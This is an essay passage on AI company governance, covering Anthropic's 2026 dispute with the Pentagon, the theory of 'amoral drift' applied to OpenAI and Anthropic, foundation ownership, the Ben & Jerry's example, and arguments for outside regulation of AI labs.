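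A dispute over military use was a rare direct test of whether another lab will step in when one refuses. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon cut back its use of Claude. Hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. The Pentagon still had a supplier, so Anthropic's refusal mainly changed who did the work. Refusing to train a new model would probably have a larger effect, because a rival can't quickly replace months of research.

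Laws can preserve a practice after companies lose interest in it. Five of the nine companies in the index published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Max Tegmark, who founded the institute behind the index, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the labs had pushed earlier to turn their voluntary promises into law. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. His claim is as hard to test as the one against Anthropic's founders.

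Anthropic has supported tighter controls more openly than most labs, but Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) found in late July that the company was increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight. That same week, OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing the petition for pacing. Other labs seem to have found it easier to support a possible future slowdown than to support Anthropic's position in current disputes.

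### Whether a company's structure can resist commercial pressure

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift", the tendency of public companies to give up social aims over time. A bidder may offer a high price for a clean company, planning to make more money by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because their few shares won't decide the outcome. Directors who expect such a bid have reason to choose the dirtier, more profitable strategy before it arrives.

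*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies this to OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Both companies limited the power of ordinary shareholders but paid employees and big technology partners partly in shares. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders." They want profits as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. OpenAI's directors faced this pressure in November 2023, when the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

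The chapter also identifies a weakness in enforcing the duties of Anthropic's trustees. The company and large groups of its stockholders can sue the trustees. Stockholders might sue a trustee who damaged the business, but they have little reason to sue one who allowed a profitable risk.

One possible remedy is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. Another is to borrow from lenders who would forgive the debt if the company kept to its mission, or receive shares if it didn't. The company could then pay employees in cash. But someone would have to measure safety fairly, harm might appear long after the shares were granted, and few investors want to lend on such terms.

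The chapter draws on legal theory, company documents and news reports, without comparing many firms, and it "can only speculate" about what OpenAI's board misjudged. According to later testimony, at least one employee signed the staff letter out of concern for safety, which complicates the chapter's account. The theory also doesn't explain why hundreds of employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, many of them with valuable shares, signed a petition in 2026 for tools to slow AI down. Employees who own shares have a reason to want growth, but other reasons can outweigh it. Elon Musk's xAI fits the theory better, since it started as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status about a year later.

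Research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, shows that they tend to be reasonably profitable. Their structure seems to protect their purpose better when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers. OpenAI, by contrast, has put almost the same people on the boards of its foundation and its company.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) worry that people appointed to guard a mission may also do too much. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. After a long fight, Unilever let the licensee sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the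 directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where safety-minded researchers left to start competing ventures after the directors failed to remove Altman. If that is right, an attempt to restrain one lab helped create competing labs. But they count Mira Murati among those researchers, and she has said her complaints about Altman were about his management. They also have only two examples, one of them from an ice cream company, of guardians whom investors couldn't remove.

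They approve of the investors' power to end Anthropic's trust because it should discourage the trustees from overreaching. Someone who fears amoral drift would object to that power because it restrains the trustees.

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, examined how corporations had handled earlier technologies that could improve lives and also do massive harm. He argued that society needs outside regulation as well as good governance inside companies. A rule that applied to every lab would also weaken the labs' main excuse for loosening their pledges, which is that their competitors might not keep the same ones.
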